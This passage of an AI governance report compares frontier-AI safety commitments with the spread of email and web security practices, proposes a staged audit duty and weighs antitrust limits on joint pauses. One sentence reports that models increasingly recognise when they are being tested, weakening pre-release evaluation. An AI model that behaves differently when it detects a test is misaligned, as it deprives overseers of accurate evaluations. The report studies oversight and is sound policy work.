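Even a published audit may show little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what counts as independent. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the main risks out of scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does lack these definitions.

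The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before its final passage, bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

Other states are deciding who may act as an auditor. One new California law starts the process of setting standards for AI auditors, and another bars anyone from offering AI audits without registering, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Registration could make early audits more credible, or delay them if auditors have to wait for the register to open.

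Certificate authorities offer a warning about timing, because Mozilla's rule requiring detailed audit reports comes sixteen years after DigiNotar's collapse.

### Pausing and model weights

To meet the test for pausing, at least two of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI must be obliged to stop training or releasing a model when it reaches a threshold set in advance. A court, regulator or other outside body must be able to enforce the obligation, and it must apply regardless of what rivals do. A policy that the company can rewrite doesn't count, even if a state could fine the company for breaking the current version.

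Safety commitments have mostly loosened recently, as four leading developers have weakened or abandoned earlier pledges. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building Trust* that security usually lags years behind a new technology until a major incident makes the industry correct itself. The Accord came within months of such an incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, but it set no threshold at which a company must stop.

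Certificate authorities also resisted shorter certificate lifetimes, which would have burdened each of them, until Apple imposed the change on everyone. No one in AI can impose a practice on the whole industry as Apple did. The US government has come closest, when it used export controls to have an Anthropic model suspended, but a single order doesn't set a rule for the industry.

Disclosure about the security of model weights is easier to obtain but harder to make useful. Eleven of the twelve frameworks already discuss the subject, and Illinois will require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. A general description would satisfy the law, but outsiders would learn little from it, and a more detailed one could help someone steal the weights.

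Outside testing offers a way around this, because the tester can see the details and publish only a conclusion. The forecast comes true if at least three of the six signatories publicly state what kinds of attacker their protections should stop, such as criminal groups or foreign intelligence services, and name an outside body that tested those protections during 2027. A general certificate for the company's office systems doesn't count. The outcome will probably match that of the audit forecast, since both could come true if the auditors hired under the Accord examine weight security and publish their conclusions.

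### Logins and labels

There are enough agent tool servers to plot an adoption curve, but only one study gives a suitable starting point. Zhou and colleagues found in May 2026 that about 59% of live remote servers required a login, key or token. The test is to repeat this measurement with the same method in late 2027.

The share of servers with a login will probably rise as developers replace short-lived servers with ones built from newer kits. It is unlikely to approach 100%, because some servers don't need a login and the protocol doesn't require one. Every server that Zhou and colleagues could test fully had a flaw in its login, and there is about an 80% chance that most servers in a similar test in late 2027 will still have such a flaw.

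The test for labels is to repeat, in the last quarter of 2027, the September 2026 study of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Their figure of 33% for other people's deepfakes came from a small sample, so the repeat needs at least 200 deepfakes to reduce the margin of error to about seven percentage points.

The same repeat should measure test uploads made directly with AI generators. In 2026 about half of these probably had a label visible without clicking, and the estimate for late 2027 is 60% to 85%. This share should rise faster because California's requirements for large platforms take effect in January 2027. Those requirements will do less to get the deepfakes that matter most labeled, since their makers can remove the signals before posting.

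Platforms that remove provenance data from images cause much the same problem as mailing lists that break email signatures. The problem should be easier to fix on platforms, because a few companies run them, while thousands of separate organisations run mailing lists.

### Where the comparison with the internet is weak

An AI developer that ignores a promise to pause may gain months on its rivals in a market where customers switch quickly, whereas a website owner who ignored HTTPS in 2015 typically saved only the price of a certificate and some tedious work. This difference is the biggest weakness in the comparison with certificate lifetimes and the main reason the estimate for pausing is only 10%. Competition also affects audits, because a damaging finding could send customers to a rival. Frameworks, logins and labels are inexpensive and much less affected by competition.

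There is also no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, whereas a browser can check a certificate's timestamp and get a yes or no in a fraction of a second. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, distinguish security flaws, which are already in the software before anyone finds them, from safety hazards, which may appear years after release and whose severity people may disagree about. They add that developers have no common way of reporting safety information, so even carefully developed models are hard to compare.

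Protecting logins and model weights is a security problem, so the record of email and web security should be a fair guide to both. It is a weaker guide to audits and conditions for pausing, which depend on judging whether a model is dangerous. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without knowing whether the test was any good.

Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI also changes faster than the methods for checking it. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are in a test. An annual audit may cover a model that the company has already replaced. One answer is to test more often. Desai describes a new service that combines an ordinary audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. For now, the pace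 of change makes the forecasts for audits and pausing less certain. It should affect the forecast for frameworks less, since a company can keep the same document through several generations of models.

Several estimates could easily change because so few firms are involved. If two of the six signatories merged, or one changed its mind, the forecasts for audits and weight security could reverse. A small group is also easier to persuade, and AI has even fewer leading developers than there were certificate authorities for Google to persuade to log their certificates. However, nobody has the power to exclude AI developers that refuse. If a government acquired that power, the estimates for frameworks, audits and pausing could all be too low.

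### What others have predicted

Most published AI forecasts are about what models will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues, for example, use work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute in their scenarios for how AI capabilities might develop by 2030. Predictions about safety practices tend to lack numbers, so they can be compared only roughly with the estimates above.

Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard inconvenient safety policies. Their prediction has held up fairly well for promises to pause, which supports a low estimate for those promises. It has held up less well for safety frameworks, since none of the twelve developers had withdrawn its framework altogether by September 2026. Ziosi expects AI incidents to become more frequent and more serious. If they do, the estimates for audits and weight security may be too low, because new commitments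 have followed past incidents.

The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing system for AI auditors in early 2027, if a study they ordered goes to plan. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state rules. A federal override before 2028 would remove Illinois's audit requirement, the first in law, before any developer had to meet it.

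Predictions about internet security have a mixed record, even when the forecasters knew the field well. Felt and colleagues correctly forecast the growth of HTTPS, but they could extend a steady trend across millions of sites. Ozment and Schechter had no such trend when they predicted how DNSSEC could spread, and most domains still lack it. Most of the AI forecasts here are closer to the DNSSEC prediction, because they have little or no steady trend to extend.

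## Where regulators can act, and what earlier interventions achieved

In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to do something that Google and Yahoo have never required of bulk senders, which was to set DMARC to p=reject. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the order, Binding Operational Directive 18-01, on 16 October. CISA's *Enhance Email and Web Security*, from the department's cybersecurity agency, gives the main dates:

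- By 15 January 2018, each agency domain needed SPF and DMARC records, with at least p=none and an address for reports.
- By 13 February 2018, every public website had to use only HTTPS.
- By 16 October 2018, every domain had to use p=reject.

Agencies had nine months between the two DMARC deadlines to read the reports and identify their legitimate senders. CISA describes p=none as a temporary setting that is "only meaningful when coupled with reporting". Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days, and DHS checked it by scanning their domains.

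### What the US order achieved

Reported compliance with the federal order at the final deadline ranged from 57% to 74%. The vendor Agari found 851 of 1,144 domains (74%) at p=reject, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* put compliance at 60.5% of 1,311 domains, and Valimail put it at 57% of 1,315. Agari's 851 domains would be 65% of Proofpoint's larger total, so the choice of domains probably explains much of the difference. A DHS official quoted in Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018) gave 67%, up from 8% when the order came out.

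Agencies' compliance kept rising after the deadline. *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that agencies met each email and web requirement on 83% to 99% of domains by May 2019. By comparison, 21.5% of the top million domains fully enforced DMARC in July 2026, more than two years after the Google and Yahoo rules.

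The comparison somewhat overstates the order's effect. An agency can't refuse an order from its own government, and many federal domains were easy to protect because they never sent mail. In July 2018, 52% of the domains were at p=reject, but two-thirds of those sent no mail, according to an Agari study reported in MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. Only about 18% of all domains both sent mail and rejected forgeries. Even so, the same study found that 67% of the Fortune 500 had published no DMARC policy.

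GAO found that only six of 83 agencies met every requirement on every domain in October 2018. The count was also six in May 2019, after three agencies had joined the group and three had dropped out. An agency with many domains can miss this standard even when nearly all of them comply, and one agency had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. If each of 100 domains independently has a 97% chance of being set up correctly, the chance that all of them are is about 5%.

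The order banned an old encryption method called 3DES, but more than 50 agencies used email vendors that didn't let customers turn it off. DHS had to approach the vendors itself, and it granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline.

The order also did little for anyone outside the federal government. CISA's general guidance, *Enhance Email & Web Security*, recommends that other organisations start with p=none as a minimum. *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace*, published in Small Wars Journal, objected that attackers routinely get around DMARC. That is true of attackers who use look-alike domains, which the order could not have stopped.

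### Comply or explain in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has had a softer rule since 2008. Central government bodies that buy IT must ask suppliers for every relevant standard on an official list or explain in their annual reports why they did not. The rule now also covers local government. An advisory body called Forum Standaardisatie maintains the list, which had 42 standards in 2025, including HTTPS, DMARC and DNSSEC.

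*Open standaarden bij aanbestedingen 2025* (Bosma, de Groot and Gunsing, 2026) examined 70 government tenders. Buyers had asked for a relevant standard in 534 of 1,080 cases (49%), and the share has been around half for years. Only four tenders included every standard they should have. The buyers behind the other 66 owed an explanation, but the ministries' annual reports contained hardly any. The education ministry reported that it hadn't deviated from the rule in 2025, but by the researchers' count it had. It had a tender in the sample, and the only two complete tenders from central government came from the defence and agriculture ministries.

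Buyers asked for two information security standards, ISO 27001 and 27002, far more often than most others. Both are part of a well-known government security baseline, so a buyer who requires the baseline in a tender also requires both standards without having to remember each one.

For several internet standards, the Dutch government also set dates by which existing systems had to comply, without the option of explaining why they didn't. It measures compliance twice a year and publishes the results for each domain. Forum Standaardisatie's *Meting Informatieveiligheidstandaarden overheid begin 2025* (2025) found that 64% of previously measured domains met all the web security standards and 54% met all the email ones. Across all the domains measured, 84% had a strict DMARC policy, about four times the share among popular domains. But the deadline for that policy was the end of 2019, and the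 government as a whole had missed all its targets.

Making a standard compulsory by law changed little in the Netherlands. Since July 2023, Dutch law has required HTTPS and HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to connect to a site only over an encrypted connection. In March 2025, 85% of government domains redirected visitors to HTTPS and 76% had HSTS, while 91% had DNSSEC, which had a target date but was not required by law. Forum Standaardisatie, the Dutch government's standards body, saw no significant effect from the law and blamed the lack of an effective way to make individual organisations comply.

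Threatening to close non-compliant websites appears to work. Forum Standaardisatie recommends setting deadlines after which the government closes such sites, and writes that this leads to compliance in 99% of cases. The figure is a rule of thumb from a policy recommendation rather than a study result, but it fits what happened when browser makers threatened certificate authorities.

A request from the Dutch government also led Microsoft to add full support for DANE, the standard for encrypted delivery between mail servers, to its hosted email in October 2024. By the following spring, about a third of the government organisations using the service had set it up. The rest still had to enable it themselves, because Microsoft had not switched it on by default.

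In February 2026 the state secretary told parliament that growth in adoption had stopped and promised stronger enforcement, including plans to check tenders before the government publishes them (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The same month, staff at the advisory body, Forum Standaardisatie, acknowledged that the measurements can't show whether the standards serve their underlying goals. They proposed also tracking whether the government is becoming dependent on fewer suppliers (Forum Standaardisatie, *Oplegnotitie adoptie ter bespreking besluitvorming*, 2026).

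### Payment card rules

Card companies can impose security rules without legislation, because an online shop that can't accept cards loses most of its customers. Their standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council, published a new version of its rules in 2022. That version included 51 requirements that became mandatory only after 31 March 2025, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *PCI DSS Future-Dated Controls*. One raised the minimum password length to 12 characters, with an exception for systems that can't support it.

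Three years' notice was not enough for some firms. Shortly before the deadline, the PCI Security Standards Council said on its podcast, *Coffee with the Council*, that firms had asked for more help with two of the rules for online shops. It responded by issuing new guidance and changing the questionnaire that some merchants use to assess themselves. Merchants report to their banks and the card companies rather than to the public, so outsiders can't easily tell how many complied.

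The card rules also show how a mandate can leave a shared protection optional. One new requirement is that firms protect their own staff against phishing. But the accompanying guidance, which Tea quotes in *Best Practices for Anti-Phishing Mechanisms*, only encourages firms to consider DMARC, which mostly protects other people.

### Seven levers, from the strongest evidence to the weakest

| Lever | Who acts | Obstacle it removes | How it fails |
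|---|---|---|---|
| Credible power to exclude | A regulator or gatekeeper | Refusing costs nothing | Too many customers depend on the firm, so nobody believes the threat |
| A minimum that protects, with dated steps up to it | Whoever sets the requirement | Firms stop at the cheapest setting that passes | The setting is wrong, or suppliers don't support it |
| Free tools and subsidies | Governments, charities or industry | Cost and lack of expertise | Firms install the tool but don't use it |
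| Duties on gatekeepers | A regulator, through cloud companies, app stores and sellers of business software | Thousands of owners must each act | The gatekeeper lacks control, or competes with the firms it polices |
| Public measurement | A regulator or researchers | Nobody can see who is behind | Nothing happens to those who are |
| Legal floors that bind all rivals | A legislature | Careful firms lose customers to careless ones | Nobody enforces the law, or the floor is too low |
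| Purchasing rules | Governments and large companies | No customer asks for the practice | Buyers leave the requirement out |

The order reflects how clearly past results show that each lever changes what firms do.

The power to exclude comes first because browser makers have used it repeatedly, and certificate authorities changed their conduct in response. It worked partly because the penalty avoided disrupting customers. Chrome rejected Entrust's new certificates but kept accepting existing ones until they expired. An AI regulator could likewise block a developer's next model while leaving its current ones available. A regulator that could only shut down all of a developer's models would hesitate to act, and the developer would expect it to hesitate.

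The US order is the best evidence for a protective minimum. Google and the US government both started at p=none, but only the government set a date for moving beyond it. An AI law could accept a published framework as the first step and set from the start the date when outside testing becomes compulsory.

Let's Encrypt showed that free tools can help spread a safety practice, and registries showed that payments can too, by paying registrars to sign domains. Public money could fund a login component that anyone can add to an agent tool server, or shared tests of dangerous AI abilities. However, free tools don't compensate a developer if adopting a safety practice means losing its lead over rivals.

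Duties on gatekeepers rank fourth because the evidence for them is partly indirect. A provider can decide whether all its customers adopt a practice, as post-quantum encryption showed, but regulators have rarely ordered providers to act. One order that worked was ICANN's requirement that newer top-level domains use DNSSEC. A law could require cloud companies to put a login on new agent tool servers by default, app stores to reject apps that strip AI labels, and sellers of business software to offer only models with a current audit. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would then be judging AI developers that they compete with or invest in, so the law itself would have to specify the test they apply.

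Public measurement works better when it is combined with an order to act. In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to fix critical security flaws within 30 days of its scans detecting them. The Government Accountability Office reports that the share fixed on time rose from 58% in the first year to 87% in the second. It fell to 61% in the fourth year, when a government shutdown sent many of the responsible staff home. In the Netherlands, adoption of security practices remained far below the targets after years of regular measurement without penalties.

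The evidence for legal minimum standards is weak so far, because the Dutch HTTPS law had little effect and AI laws such as California's SB 53 are too new to judge. Such standards may still matter most for AI, since they are the main way to keep a careful developer from losing business to a careless one. Wang and colleagues say that voluntary measures are less likely to change markets, which most hinders practices that need companies to act together.

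Purchasing rules are the last option. Dutch buyers have ignored about half of theirs for years, and the main success has been Microsoft's support for DANE. A government could do better by writing one AI safety baseline and automatically making it part of every contract, as the Dutch security baseline does for the ISO standards.

### An audit duty in full

Scans can check a website from outside, but most AI safety controls are inside the company. DHS had the same problem with federal agencies. GAO found that DHS verified compliance with two of its five orders by scanning and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three, largely because it couldn't see inside their networks. DHS also sent people in to examine the most important systems, but completed only 73 of the 142 assessments required in the 2019 financial year. Agencies fixed 36 of 196 serious weaknesses within the required 30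 days. An audit duty for AI therefore has to cover few enough companies for the regulator to audit them all, and allow realistic time for repairs.

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. A more complete duty could work as follows.

**Accreditation.** A public regulator would accredit auditors, approving them separately to check a company's procedures and to test its models. It would assign an auditor to each developer, and the developer would pay a fee fixed in advance, so the auditor would gain nothing by being lenient. Nobody could audit controls they helped design. Each year the regulator would repeat a few audits at random and suspend auditors who had missed serious faults. With perhaps ten developers, two or three repeats would be a meaningful check.

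Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor publishes a list of every commitment and control it examined, marked "met", "not met" or "could not check". The auditor also reports which models it had access to, including unreleased ones, and how it tested them. The developer can ask to remove security details and trade secrets, but the regulator sees the full text and decides whether to remove them.

If an audit finds a minor fault, the developer gets 90 days to fix it and the auditor checks again. If the fault is serious, such as missing safeguards on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can't release a more capable model until the auditor confirms the fix. Existing models stay available unless they are an immediate danger. The developer can appeal to a court or an independent panel, which certificate authorities can't do when Chrome rejects them.

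**Tightening.** The law fixes every step in advance, so moving to the next one doesn't require another vote.

| Months after the duty starts | What the developer must do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give the regulator a list of its safety commitments and accept an auditor | Daily fine |
| 6 | Undergo a first public audit of whether it kept those commitments | Fine for obstructing the audit, but no penalty for bad results |
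| 12 | Meet a minimum set of controls written by the regulator | Public repair deadline |
| 18 | Let the auditor test unreleased models | Fine based on revenue |
| 24 | Pass a full audit before releasing a more capable model | The release waits |

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for biological risks, and the auditor discovers that staff reused test results from an earlier version. At month 6, the public learns about it and the developer is embarrassed. At month 24, the same discovery delays the release until the developer tests the new model.

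The audit at month 6, like p=none with a report address, is meant to find problems before they have consequences. A developer could pass it by promising very little, so the regulator's own minimum has to follow soon after. The regulator should also be able to postpone a step once, for up to six months and with published reasons, in case a requirement proves impossible to meet, as the ban on 3DES did for many agencies.

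### When safety cooperation breaks competition law

Leading developers could agree on some of these practices without waiting for a law, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. A company that acts alone has much more freedom. Apple, for example, limited certificate lifetimes on its own after an industry vote rejected the idea. A competitor clause is also usually lawful, because each developer decides for itself whether to use it.

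A safety motive doesn't make an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Ten years later, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the Court refused to shield from liability makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code.

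Rivals can also agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers that agreed with each other not to exceed a weak safeguard could face similar penalties.

The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Sharing accident reports or test methods is fairly safe if they leave out prices and product plans. An open, voluntary standard is usually acceptable too. Jointly refusing to deal with companies that don't meet the standard is much riskier, especially for firms with a large market share. An agreement to delay new models is riskier still, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

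Supporters of an antitrust exemption can point out that each developer may be willing to pause only if it is sure the others will. An agreement would provide that assurance, but under American antitrust law anyone it harmed could sue for three times their losses. Several leading companies have endorsed the option of a joint pause, but they would find it hard to negotiate one if their lawyers won't let them discuss it.

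One argument against an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already dominate business spending on AI. If they were allowed to coordinate, they could write safety rules that only they can afford to follow, or use a pause to save money and keep prices high. A law that requires the same safeguards from everyone would also assure each company that its rivals must adopt them, without letting the companies make the rules in private.

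This makes a broad antitrust exemption hard to justify, but a narrow one could be useful while there is no such law. A regulator would approve each agreement in advance and publish it. Any developer could join, all would be free to adopt stricter safeguards, and the approval would expire after a year or two. The United States already has something similar in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but whether it could cover a pause in AI development is untested.

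### The case against acting early

DMARC is one of the best arguments against early mandates. The US government ordered p=reject for every agency domain, but the 2026 standard advises against that setting for general-purpose mail domains. A government that chose a questionable setting for a technology as old as email could easily do worse with AI, where tests for danger are still unreliable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches.

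This is a strong reason not to write particular tests or thresholds into law, but a weaker reason to avoid duties that don't depend on settled science, such as reporting accidents, giving auditors access and keeping published promises. Waiting is also risky because early designs can become hard to replace, as MCP's early login method did. A law can require the regulator to review each technical rule every year or two, so that mistakes don't last.

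The best-supported objection to such rules is that they encourage box-ticking. Many domains have a DMARC record that does nothing, and Dutch ministries endorse a policy that their own buyers often ignore. But these rules accepted a document or a statement as enough, or had no penalty. US federal agencies did much better when DHS scanned their domains and required, at a minimum, a setting that blocked forged email. AI regulators will find this harder to copy because they can't scan most of what matters, and a poor audit can also become a formality.

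Compliance costs small firms proportionally more than large ones. California and New York largely avoid this problem by exempting developers with lower revenue from their framework rules. The exemption will become a problem if small companies can build dangerous models cheaply. A threshold based on what a model can do would then work better, although the tests for measuring that are unreliable.

Finally, strict rules could drive developers abroad. Moving achieves little if the rules apply to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's do, because a developer would also have to stop selling there to avoid them. This argument is much weaker for openly released models, which people can download from anywhere. Most of what American businesses spend on open models already goes to Chinese developers, and a regulator in Illinois or Brussels can't stop someone from running a copy they already have.
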